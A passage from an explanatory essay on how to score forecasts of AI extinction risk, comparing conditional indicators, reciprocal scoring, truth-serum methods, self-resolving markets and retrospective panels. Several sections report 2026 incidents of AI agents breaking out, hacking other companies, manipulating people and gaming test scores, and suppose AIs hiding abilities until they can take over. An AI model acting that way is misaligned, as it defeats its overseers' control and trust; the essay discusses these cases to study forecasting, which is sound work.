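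A pair also doesn't show what causes what. The shutdown of a power-seeking AI would be a sign that such AIs exist, so a rise from 13% to 45% wouldn't mean that shutting one down is dangerous.

### The step that stays unscored

An indicator divides a forecast of doom into a part that people can check and a part that they can't. Suppose two forecasters both give an indicator a 10% chance of resolving YES, but one thinks a YES would mean a 50% chance of doom and the other thinks it would mean 1%. When the indicator resolves, they get identical scores, although they disagree about how strongly it predicts doom, which was the reason to ask about it.

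Once the indicator has resolved, the surviving half of a conditional pair becomes an ordinary forecast of extinction, with the same scoring weight of zero. A forecaster who cared only about points would report 0% for both halves, and the value of information calculated from her answers would also be zero.

Value of information can't show whether an earlier question is really connected to the final one, because it measures what a forecaster believes about the connection. If she wrongly thinks that an AI accident would make doom likely, the accident will still score highly as an indicator for her. McCaslin and colleagues warn that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts, and there is little research on how best to ask for them.

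They suggest asking participants again as the questions resolve, from 2030, to see whether people change their forecasts by as much as they predicted. This would be a useful test of self-knowledge, since a forecaster who said she would go to 50% but actually goes to 22% has predicted her own views badly. But a forecaster who does go to 50% may still be wrong about the risk. A good record on the indicators themselves would not settle whether she is right either, because short-run accuracy was only weakly related to views about long-term risk in the 2022 tournament.

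Another idea is to use a series of disasters, each larger than the one before, and extrapolate from the ones people can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard on which AI models forecast AI disasters. According to Harford, the disasters range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of a tenth of humanity.

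Small asteroid impacts can help forecast large ones, because a large asteroid is a bigger version of a small one. Judging by their forecasts, the experts don't seem to see AI that way. They give a 62% chance to an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 2% chance to one that kills a tenth of humanity. The second death toll is about 16 million times as high, but its probability is only about 30 times lower. If the experts mostly expect small disasters to come from errors and large ones from something more deliberate, counting the small ones won't reveal much about the large ones.

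### Doom without warning, and warnings that people heed

In the 1,000 histories described earlier, 200 end in doom, and the warning event comes first in only 50 of those 200. So a forecaster who thinks the event would raise her forecast from 20% to 50% also thinks that doom, if it comes, has a three in four chance of coming without that warning. Someone who expects a sudden takeover by an AI that hides its abilities until it can win should find most indicators even less useful.

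A fast takeover could also prevent the indicator from resolving. The highest-scoring question in the Conditional Trees study needs a panel of experts to assess the world's response after a million deaths. If the first AI disaster to kill a million people killed everyone else too, no panel would be left to resolve the question. Dramatic indicators therefore share some of the final question's bias towards NO.

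Warnings that people act on cause a different problem. Suppose an AI accident would persuade our forecaster that the chance of doom is 50% if nobody responds. She thinks strict new rules would reduce it to 10%, and gives governments a 60% chance of passing them. Her forecast after the accident should be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%, not much above the 20% she started with. If she gave the rules an 80% chance, her forecast would be 18%, slightly lower than before the accident. The accident would teach her a great deal about how dangerous AI is, but a question about it would have almost no value of information about whether doom happens.

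Forecasters in the institute's 2026 survey disagreed about this. Some expected warning events to lead to protective laws before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The million-deaths question deals with this problem by requiring that the response be ineffective, which may be one reason it scored well. But this requirement makes the question harder to resolve, because a panel has to judge whether a response has noticeably reduced the risk of something that hasn't happened again.

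In response to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. Forecasters at Sentinel, a group that watches for emerging catastrophes, gave it an 18% chance of passing the House before 3 January 2027. They gave a 2.6% chance that OpenAI or anyone working there would face charges, penalties or other formal enforcement over the attack by the end of 2027. If they are right, people who expect warnings to bring quick action may be too optimistic, though one bill and one company are a small sample.

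Government responses can also fall outside the wording of the questions meant to track them. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

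### Did the incidents of 2026 resolve anything?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, says that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, were widely active online in June, and were hacking other companies by July. It also describes a similar incident involving Anthropic, in which agents manipulated people. Yudkowsky and his co-writers expect doom, but *Is This the Singularity?*, from the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future, gives a similar account of the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together to get better test scores.

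These events look a lot like what the question writers had in mind. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* resolves YES if credible sources report that developers have tried to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems that cost at least $5 million, after it did at least one of seven things. The seven include hacking, manipulating people, and getting around the developers' attempts to restrain it. OpenAI's leading models presumably cost far more than that minimum.

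The remaining condition is that OpenAI tried to "disable or destroy" the system. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of agents being wiped out and restarted several times over the summer. A resolver could reasonably answer YES if a group of running agents counts as a "system", but probably not if the system is the underlying model, which the company can start again the next day. The reason for the shutdown might matter too. The question's title includes "due to", but the criteria require only that the attempt to disable the system come after the bad behaviour, so routine deletion at the end of a test might qualify under the criteria alone.

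The question about METR is further from resolving YES. Yudkowsky and colleagues say the agents acquired resources and internet access. But to copy itself elsewhere, an AI would normally need its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fourteen forecasters on a 2026 Metaculus question collectively gave a 7% chance that anyone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken weights from OpenAI. Agents can also break out of a test without being able to survive for long or resist a determined attempt to shut them down.

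Neither question is known to have resolved, and it isn't clear whether the attack changed the forecasts on them. The latest figures for the power-seeking question predate the attack. Manifold's price was 66% in May 2025, and the 12 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* had a median of 70% in October 2024. People who already thought YES was this likely couldn't have learned very much from a YES resolution. By the law of total probability, someone who gives an indicator a 70% chance can raise her forecast of doom by at most 43% of its previous value when the indicator occurs.

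The participants in the Conditional Trees study recorded in advance how they would react. On average, the superforecasters gave the power-seeking question a 38% chance of resolving YES and the experts gave it 54%, so a YES would slightly favour the experts. The superforecasters said a YES would multiply their forecasts of extinction by 2.4 on average, which would take the group from 0.25% to about 0.6%. The experts' forecasts would rise by a factor of 1.4, from about 17% to about 24%. If a resolver decided that OpenAI's agents met the criteria, both groups would be more worried, and the gap between them would grow from about 17 percentage points to about 23.

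Newer forecasts don't show whether people have reacted like this. The institute surveyed its panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the attack. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. After the attack, the forecasts from AI models on the institute's dashboard were below 0.5% for 2030 and below 5% for 2050, according to Harford. The two sets of figures come from different forecasters, so they are compatible with a small rise, a large one or none.

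In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported that its panelists predicted a larger impact from AI by 2040 than they had predicted nine months earlier. That survey also came before the attack. Asking the same panel about catastrophe again would give a proper comparison.

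## Can forecasts be scored against other people's judgements instead of the outcome?

An organiser could pay a forecaster next week based on how closely her forecast of extinction matches other people's. She would get the money before any catastrophe, so its value to her wouldn't depend on what she thinks will happen in 2100. She would therefore no longer have a reason to shift her forecast towards 0% because a payment after extinction would be worthless to her. However, she would have a reason to report what she expects other people to say, even if she believes something different.

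*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 methods of this kind. The simplest rewards two people if their answers match. Computer scientists once used it in a game where two players typed labels for the same picture. If the picture shows an Iberian lynx, a player who recognises the species should still type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the difference. Someone who knows something unusual about AI would likewise have a reason to give the answer others are likely to give, even if she believes a different one.

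### Two teams that predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a more careful version in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). In reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit people with excellent forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't talk to each other. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. The hope is that the best way to predict what skilled forecasters will say is to work out the right answer.

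In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about two things: being close to the truth (with strength α) and being close to the others' average, for which she gets a prize (with strength π). If T is her best estimate of the truth and O is the average she expects from the others, her best report is

f = (α × T + π × O) / (α + π).

The paper leaves out the division by α + π. Without it, a forecaster with α = 1 and π = 3 who thought both numbers were 10% would report 40%.

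If the same forecaster thinks the truth is 20% but expects the others to say 1%, she should report 5.75%, and a larger prize would move her report even closer to 1%. In the model, these two estimates can't differ, because each forecaster has only one piece of evidence, which is noisy but not biased, and the others draw theirs from the same source. Her best guess about the truth is therefore also her best guess about their average. She reports it honestly, and a larger prize only makes her do more research. Real forecasters often know more about each other. For example, anyone who followed the debate about AI in 2022 could have guessed that superforecasters would give low probabilities.

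Forecasters who are scored against each other's answers may also be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each would say 0 after no work, 100 million after a quick search and 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match. Once they all give the same answer, none of them can gain by changing theirs alone, whether that answer is 500 million or 0.

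Karger and colleagues propose including someone like Anna, who always works hard on her forecasts. If Bob and Charlie know this, they can win only by working hard too. But their solution assumes that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer. After months of work in the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about extinction, so Bob would have to guess which group Anna agreed with.

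Someone with private information also has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But one person can hardly move a median, so this helps only if the person who finds the article tells her teammates and they agree that it matters. It helps less when the private information is an unusual judgement about arguments that everybody has read.

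### How well it worked on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes would go to the people with the best Brier scores. In another, they would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group had a lottery for the prizes.

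The table shows each group's median error, where lower is better. Zero is the control group's average error, which a few huge errors pushed well above its median. The first column of errors uses only each person's middle estimate, and the second uses all five points they gave to show their uncertainty.

| Group | Error, middle estimate | Error, all five points | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
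| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Lottery (control) | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as the Brier score on the middle estimates (p = 0.40) but slightly worse across all five points (p = 0.03). It beat the lottery on both measures.

This is good evidence that people will make an effort to predict what skilled forecasters will say, but all ten questions had answers that arrived within a month, because otherwise nobody could have measured the errors. The participants could look up last week's oil price, and they knew that the superforecasters could too. The instructions also told participants that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win.

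Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting a panel of proven experts, whereas the proposal is for two equally skilled groups to predict each other. The 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for the best Brier scores, which depend on actual outcomes, so they had a reason to be accurate. Neither group would have that incentive on questions about extinction. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding than people recruited online.

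A second study by Karger and colleagues came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many fewer would die under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.83). Nobody can check most of those estimates, because they concern policies that the country didn't adopt.

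People could check the forecast of total deaths. The median across both teams was 280,000 for 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. A forecaster who had said 379,000 would have been right, but she would have lost part of her bonus if the other team's median was close to 280,000. The teams didn't talk to each other, but they could easily make the same mistake because they could read the same news and epidemiological models.

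Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven forecasters said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

### Who scores well when the question is extinction?

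Tetlock and two colleagues recommended reciprocal scoring for existential risk. They also wanted forecasters to predict which questions others would find informative and which explanations others would find insightful.

In the 2022 tournament, which partly relied on reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, the participants most concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Reciprocal scoring penalises this mistake, so it would tend to favour people with low estimates of the risk. Their better scores would not show that they are better forecasters in general, or that the risk is probably low.

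But people in the majority can make the same mistake without hurting their scores. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and everyone's guess of it falls halfway between the true median and their own estimate. Someone who believes 1% guesses 1% and gets a perfect score, while someone who believes 21% guesses 11% and gets a bad one. Psychologists call this habit of seeing one's own opinion as typical the *false-consensus effect*. Both people have it to the same degree, but only the one with the unusual opinion loses points. So people with extreme estimates would tend to have poor reciprocal scores even if their estimates were right.

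### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

A method that pays people for agreeing with the majority is hard on anyone in a minority. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way around this. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many people will give each answer. She then scores well if her own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted, even if it is still rare. (She also gets points for the accuracy of her prediction.)

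Suppose the question is whether the chance of extinction through AI is above 5%. Everyone starts out thinking that either 40% or 10% of forecasters would say yes, and that the two are equally likely. One forecaster studies the arguments and concludes that the answer is yes. Her answer is a small piece of evidence about other forecasters' answers, because she was more likely to reach it if it is common. She should now think there is an 80% chance that the share is 40%, and expect 34% of forecasters to say yes. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who answers no should expect only 22% to say yes.

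| | 40% say yes | 10% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for "yes" | 26% | 23% |
| Score for answering yes | +0.42 | −0.83 |
| Score for answering no | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| Chance of this, according to her | 80% | 20% |

An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of responses to the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it. Suppose a respondent whose honest answer is yes sees an 80% chance that yes will score 0.42 and a 20% chance that it will score −0.83. Her expected score is 0.80 × 0.42 − 0.20 × 0.83, or about +0.17, for answering yes, compared with −0.12 for answering no. She therefore does best by answering honestly, even though she expects about two thirds of people to disagree with her.

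A related method treats the answer that is more common than people predicted as the one most likely to be true. If you ask Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many say yes. The people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong, so "no" is more common than predicted. The blog post *Surprising Popularity* points out that the organisers don't need to learn the truth later, so they could use the method on almost anything, including the morality of abortion.

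This works for Pennsylvania because some people know the capital, but nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone. If "above 5%" is a surprisingly common answer, worry is more widespread than people thought, but the worried people aren't necessarily better informed. They might just be quieter about their views.

The arithmetic also works only if everyone starts from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and expects everyone else to be honest. Lehmann notes that starting beliefs often differ widely in real data. He describes a study of energy prices in which experts would have received high scores for forecasting that Australian oil prices would rise by 11 to 25% or by more than 51%, but negative scores for forecasting a rise of 26 to 50%, which makes no sense as a measure of accuracy.

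### A market that pays out on its own last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay forecasters even if the outcome is never known. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability, such as 2%. The last forecast is then used in place of the outcome to score the earlier ones. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and each of the others is paid for how much they improved on the forecast just before theirs.

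If r is the last forecast, q is hers and b is the one before hers, her payment is

r × ln(q/b) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)).

A forecaster who raises the forecast from 5% to 10% gains about 0.036 if the final forecast is 12% and loses about 0.017 if it is 5%.

The last forecast is a reasonable substitute for the outcome because the person making it has seen all the others and has some evidence of her own. Forecasters near the end get a flat fee because they could otherwise earn more by misleading the person whose forecast decides their payment. Earlier forecasters can't do this as easily, because enough new evidence arrives after them to outweigh a false report.

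The design also removes the temptation for Anna, Bob and Charlie to all say 0, because if everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on it and nobody earns anything. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this design, meaning that no forecaster can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. There are other, odder equilibria, such as everyone swapping the meanings of YES and NO, but they consider these less plausible.

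The proof rests on five assumptions:

1. Forecasters are perfectly rational and don't mind risk, and they all know this about each other.
2. They share the same starting beliefs.
3. Different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so others can work out what someone knows from her number.
4. Once you know the true answer, one person's evidence tells you nothing more about another's.
5. Nobody's evidence is nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

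Srinivasan and colleagues note that all but the last of these assumptions are standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets. But if the assumptions fail in an ordinary market, there is still an outcome to correct it. On AI takeover, the second assumption looks wrong, since people who have read the same arguments still give probabilities as different as 0.1% and 20%. The fourth is doubtful too, because forecasters mostly rely on the same essays and incidents.

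Suppose the forecast starts at 1%, and a new essay should double the odds of doom, making the right answer about 2%. Ten forecasters have read the essay, but each assumes that the earlier forecasters relied on different evidence. If each of them doubles the odds, the market ends up at about 91%. The forecasters who are paid according to the final forecast make a profit, because each moved the market toward it.

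Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their market on people. Lehmann describes two trials of simpler designs that also pay out on market prices. In the first, the self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones at estimating the share of black balls in an urn. But so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have known which kind of market they were in. The second trial had only 78 participants, and its self-resolving markets did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

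### Do people follow the incentives?

Lehmann concludes that nobody should recommend these methods for policy or business yet. Many are too complicated for researchers to explain to participants, and participants can't respond to an incentive they don't understand.

Most experiments on the truth serum avoid the problem by telling people that honest answers earn the most, which works surprisingly well. In one experiment, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. A third group, who also answered hypothetically but were told that honest answers would earn the most, said 47%. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" because it depends on participants trusting the claim, which is true only if everyone else is honest and the truth serum's assumptions hold. Superforecasters might well read the original paper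 to check whether the claim is true.

People who understand the rules may learn to exploit them. In a simple repeated game, workers whose pay depended on each other's reports quickly found false answers that paid more than true ones, and they were less honest than workers on a fixed wage. The conditions were unfavourable to the method, since telling the truth took no effort and the players had many rounds to learn.

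Lehmann cites an encouraging study of unlikely events, in which people scored against a combination of others' forecasts were more accurate than people with no incentive, and about as accurate as people scored against the outcome with a Brier score. But he thinks any of these methods should be compared with asking people what they think and paying them nothing extra, which usually works fine.

### Borrowing a score from an earlier question

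*Choice-matching* combines an unanswerable question with one that will resolve. Suppose a forecaster says whether she thinks the chance of extinction from AI is above or below 5%, and also forecasts whether an AI accident will kill a thousand people by 2030. In 2030, her final score combines her own score on the accident question with the average score on that question of everyone who gave the same extinction answer. If she thinks people who share her view of extinction understand accidents best, she wants to be grouped with them, so she answers the extinction question honestly.

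This depends on a close link between the two beliefs. In a Warsaw study that Lehmann describes, researchers paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to reforestation. They assumed that people who would pay more for one would give more to the other. When they asked participants, only 54% expected this, and 25% expected the opposite.

For AI the link may not exist, since experts and superforecasters gave similar chances of a smaller AI disaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. If worried people and sceptics make almost the same forecasts on the question that resolves, a forecaster is paid the same whichever group she joins.

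### Asking people who know more

Organisers could also score today's forecasts against a later group's. For example, they might ask what a panel of experts in 2030 will say about the chance of extinction by 2100. The experts will have four more years of evidence, and most forecasters will still be interested in the result.

But the panel will meet only if humanity reaches 2030. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 20%, of which 5 percentage points fall before 2030. If the panel meets, the remaining risk is 15/95, or about 15.8%. If she expects the panel to be right on average, she should report 15.8%, even though she believes the risk is 20%.

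The problem gets worse if the panel also needs an incentive. Organisers could score the 2030 panel against a 2040 panel, and so on until 2100. Anyone alive in 2100 can see that humanity has survived, so the last panel will say 0%. The panel before it should therefore predict 0%, and so should every earlier panel, back to the present.

A *retrospective panel*, such as the Manifold poll planned for 2100, judges the risk that people faced decades earlier. Its estimate can be above 0% even if no takeover has happened. By then, experts might know that the danger had never been real, or that AI systems had come close to taking over several times. In the second case, a forecaster who said 20% could turn out to have been closer than one who said 1%.

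The surviving panels are still a biased sample, because the panels that would have reported the highest risk are the least likely to meet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is harmless and a 50% chance that it is dangerous enough to have a 50% chance of killing everyone. The overall risk today is 25%. Of 1,000 histories, 250 end in extinction. Among the 750 panels that survive, 250 discover that the risk was 50% and 500 discover that it was zero, so their average answer is about 17%. A forecaster scored on the squared distance from the panel's answer does best by reporting about 17%, even though the risk is 25%.

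The bias comes from uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, which is what people disagree about most. If everyone knew that the risk was 25%, the panels would all say 25% and the bias would disappear.

A panel could avoid the bias by judging only what the evidence supported at the time. In the example, an ideal panel would then answer 25% in every history in which humanity survived. But its members would have to disregard that survival and agree on how to weigh the evidence of the 2020s, which people already find hard today.

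### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Organisers can look for mistakes with a *consistency check*, which compares a forecaster's own forecasts with each other. If she puts extinction at 3% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, at least one number is wrong, because extinction by 2100 includes extinction by 2050. Organisers can also ask the same question in different words, or check a conditional forecast against the law of total probability. They can then score the result, for example by measuring the smallest change that would make her answers consistent.

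She can get this score today, and it doesn't depend on whether humanity survives or on what her colleagues think. The checks also suit AI forecasters. A person remembers her earlier answers and can adjust later ones to match, but a tester can start a new session with an AI model for every question, ask about extinction in hundreds of ways, and see whether the answers agree.

Failing a consistency check proves there is a mistake somewhere, but passing every check is weak evidence of accuracy, since someone who always treats extinction as impossible never contradicts herself. Comparing several AI models may not reveal the mistake either if they learned from much the same text, because they may share its errors.

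### When everybody is wrong

Suppose 100 skilled forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% because they have all overlooked one way an AI could stop people from switching it off. Anyone who took it into account would say 20%. One forecaster notices the mistake and has to decide what to report.

For the truth serum, assume the question is whether the risk is above 5%, and people predicted that 2% of answers would be yes. For the market, assume the forecast just before hers and the last forecast are both 1%. The panel in 2100 still makes the same mistake.

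| Method | She goes along with 1% | She reports 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring (lower is better) | 0 | 0.036 |
| Truth serum (higher is better) | +0.02 | −0.69 |
| Self-resolving market (higher is better) | 0 | −0.18 |
| Retrospective panel (lower is better) | 0 | 0.036 |
| Consistency checks | Pass | Pass |

Under the first four methods, she does worse if she reports the better forecast, and the consistency checks don't distinguish between the two forecasts. An ordinary Brier score would have the same fault on this question, because people could record only a NO. On questions that can resolve either way, the Brier score would eventually expose a mistake that everyone shared, as happened when both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress.

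She can still score well if she changes other people's minds. If she explains the mistake and the last forecaster in the market says 15% instead of 1%, her report of 20% earns about +0.27. Under reciprocal scoring, she would need to persuade at least half of the other team, and the rules don't allow her to talk to them.
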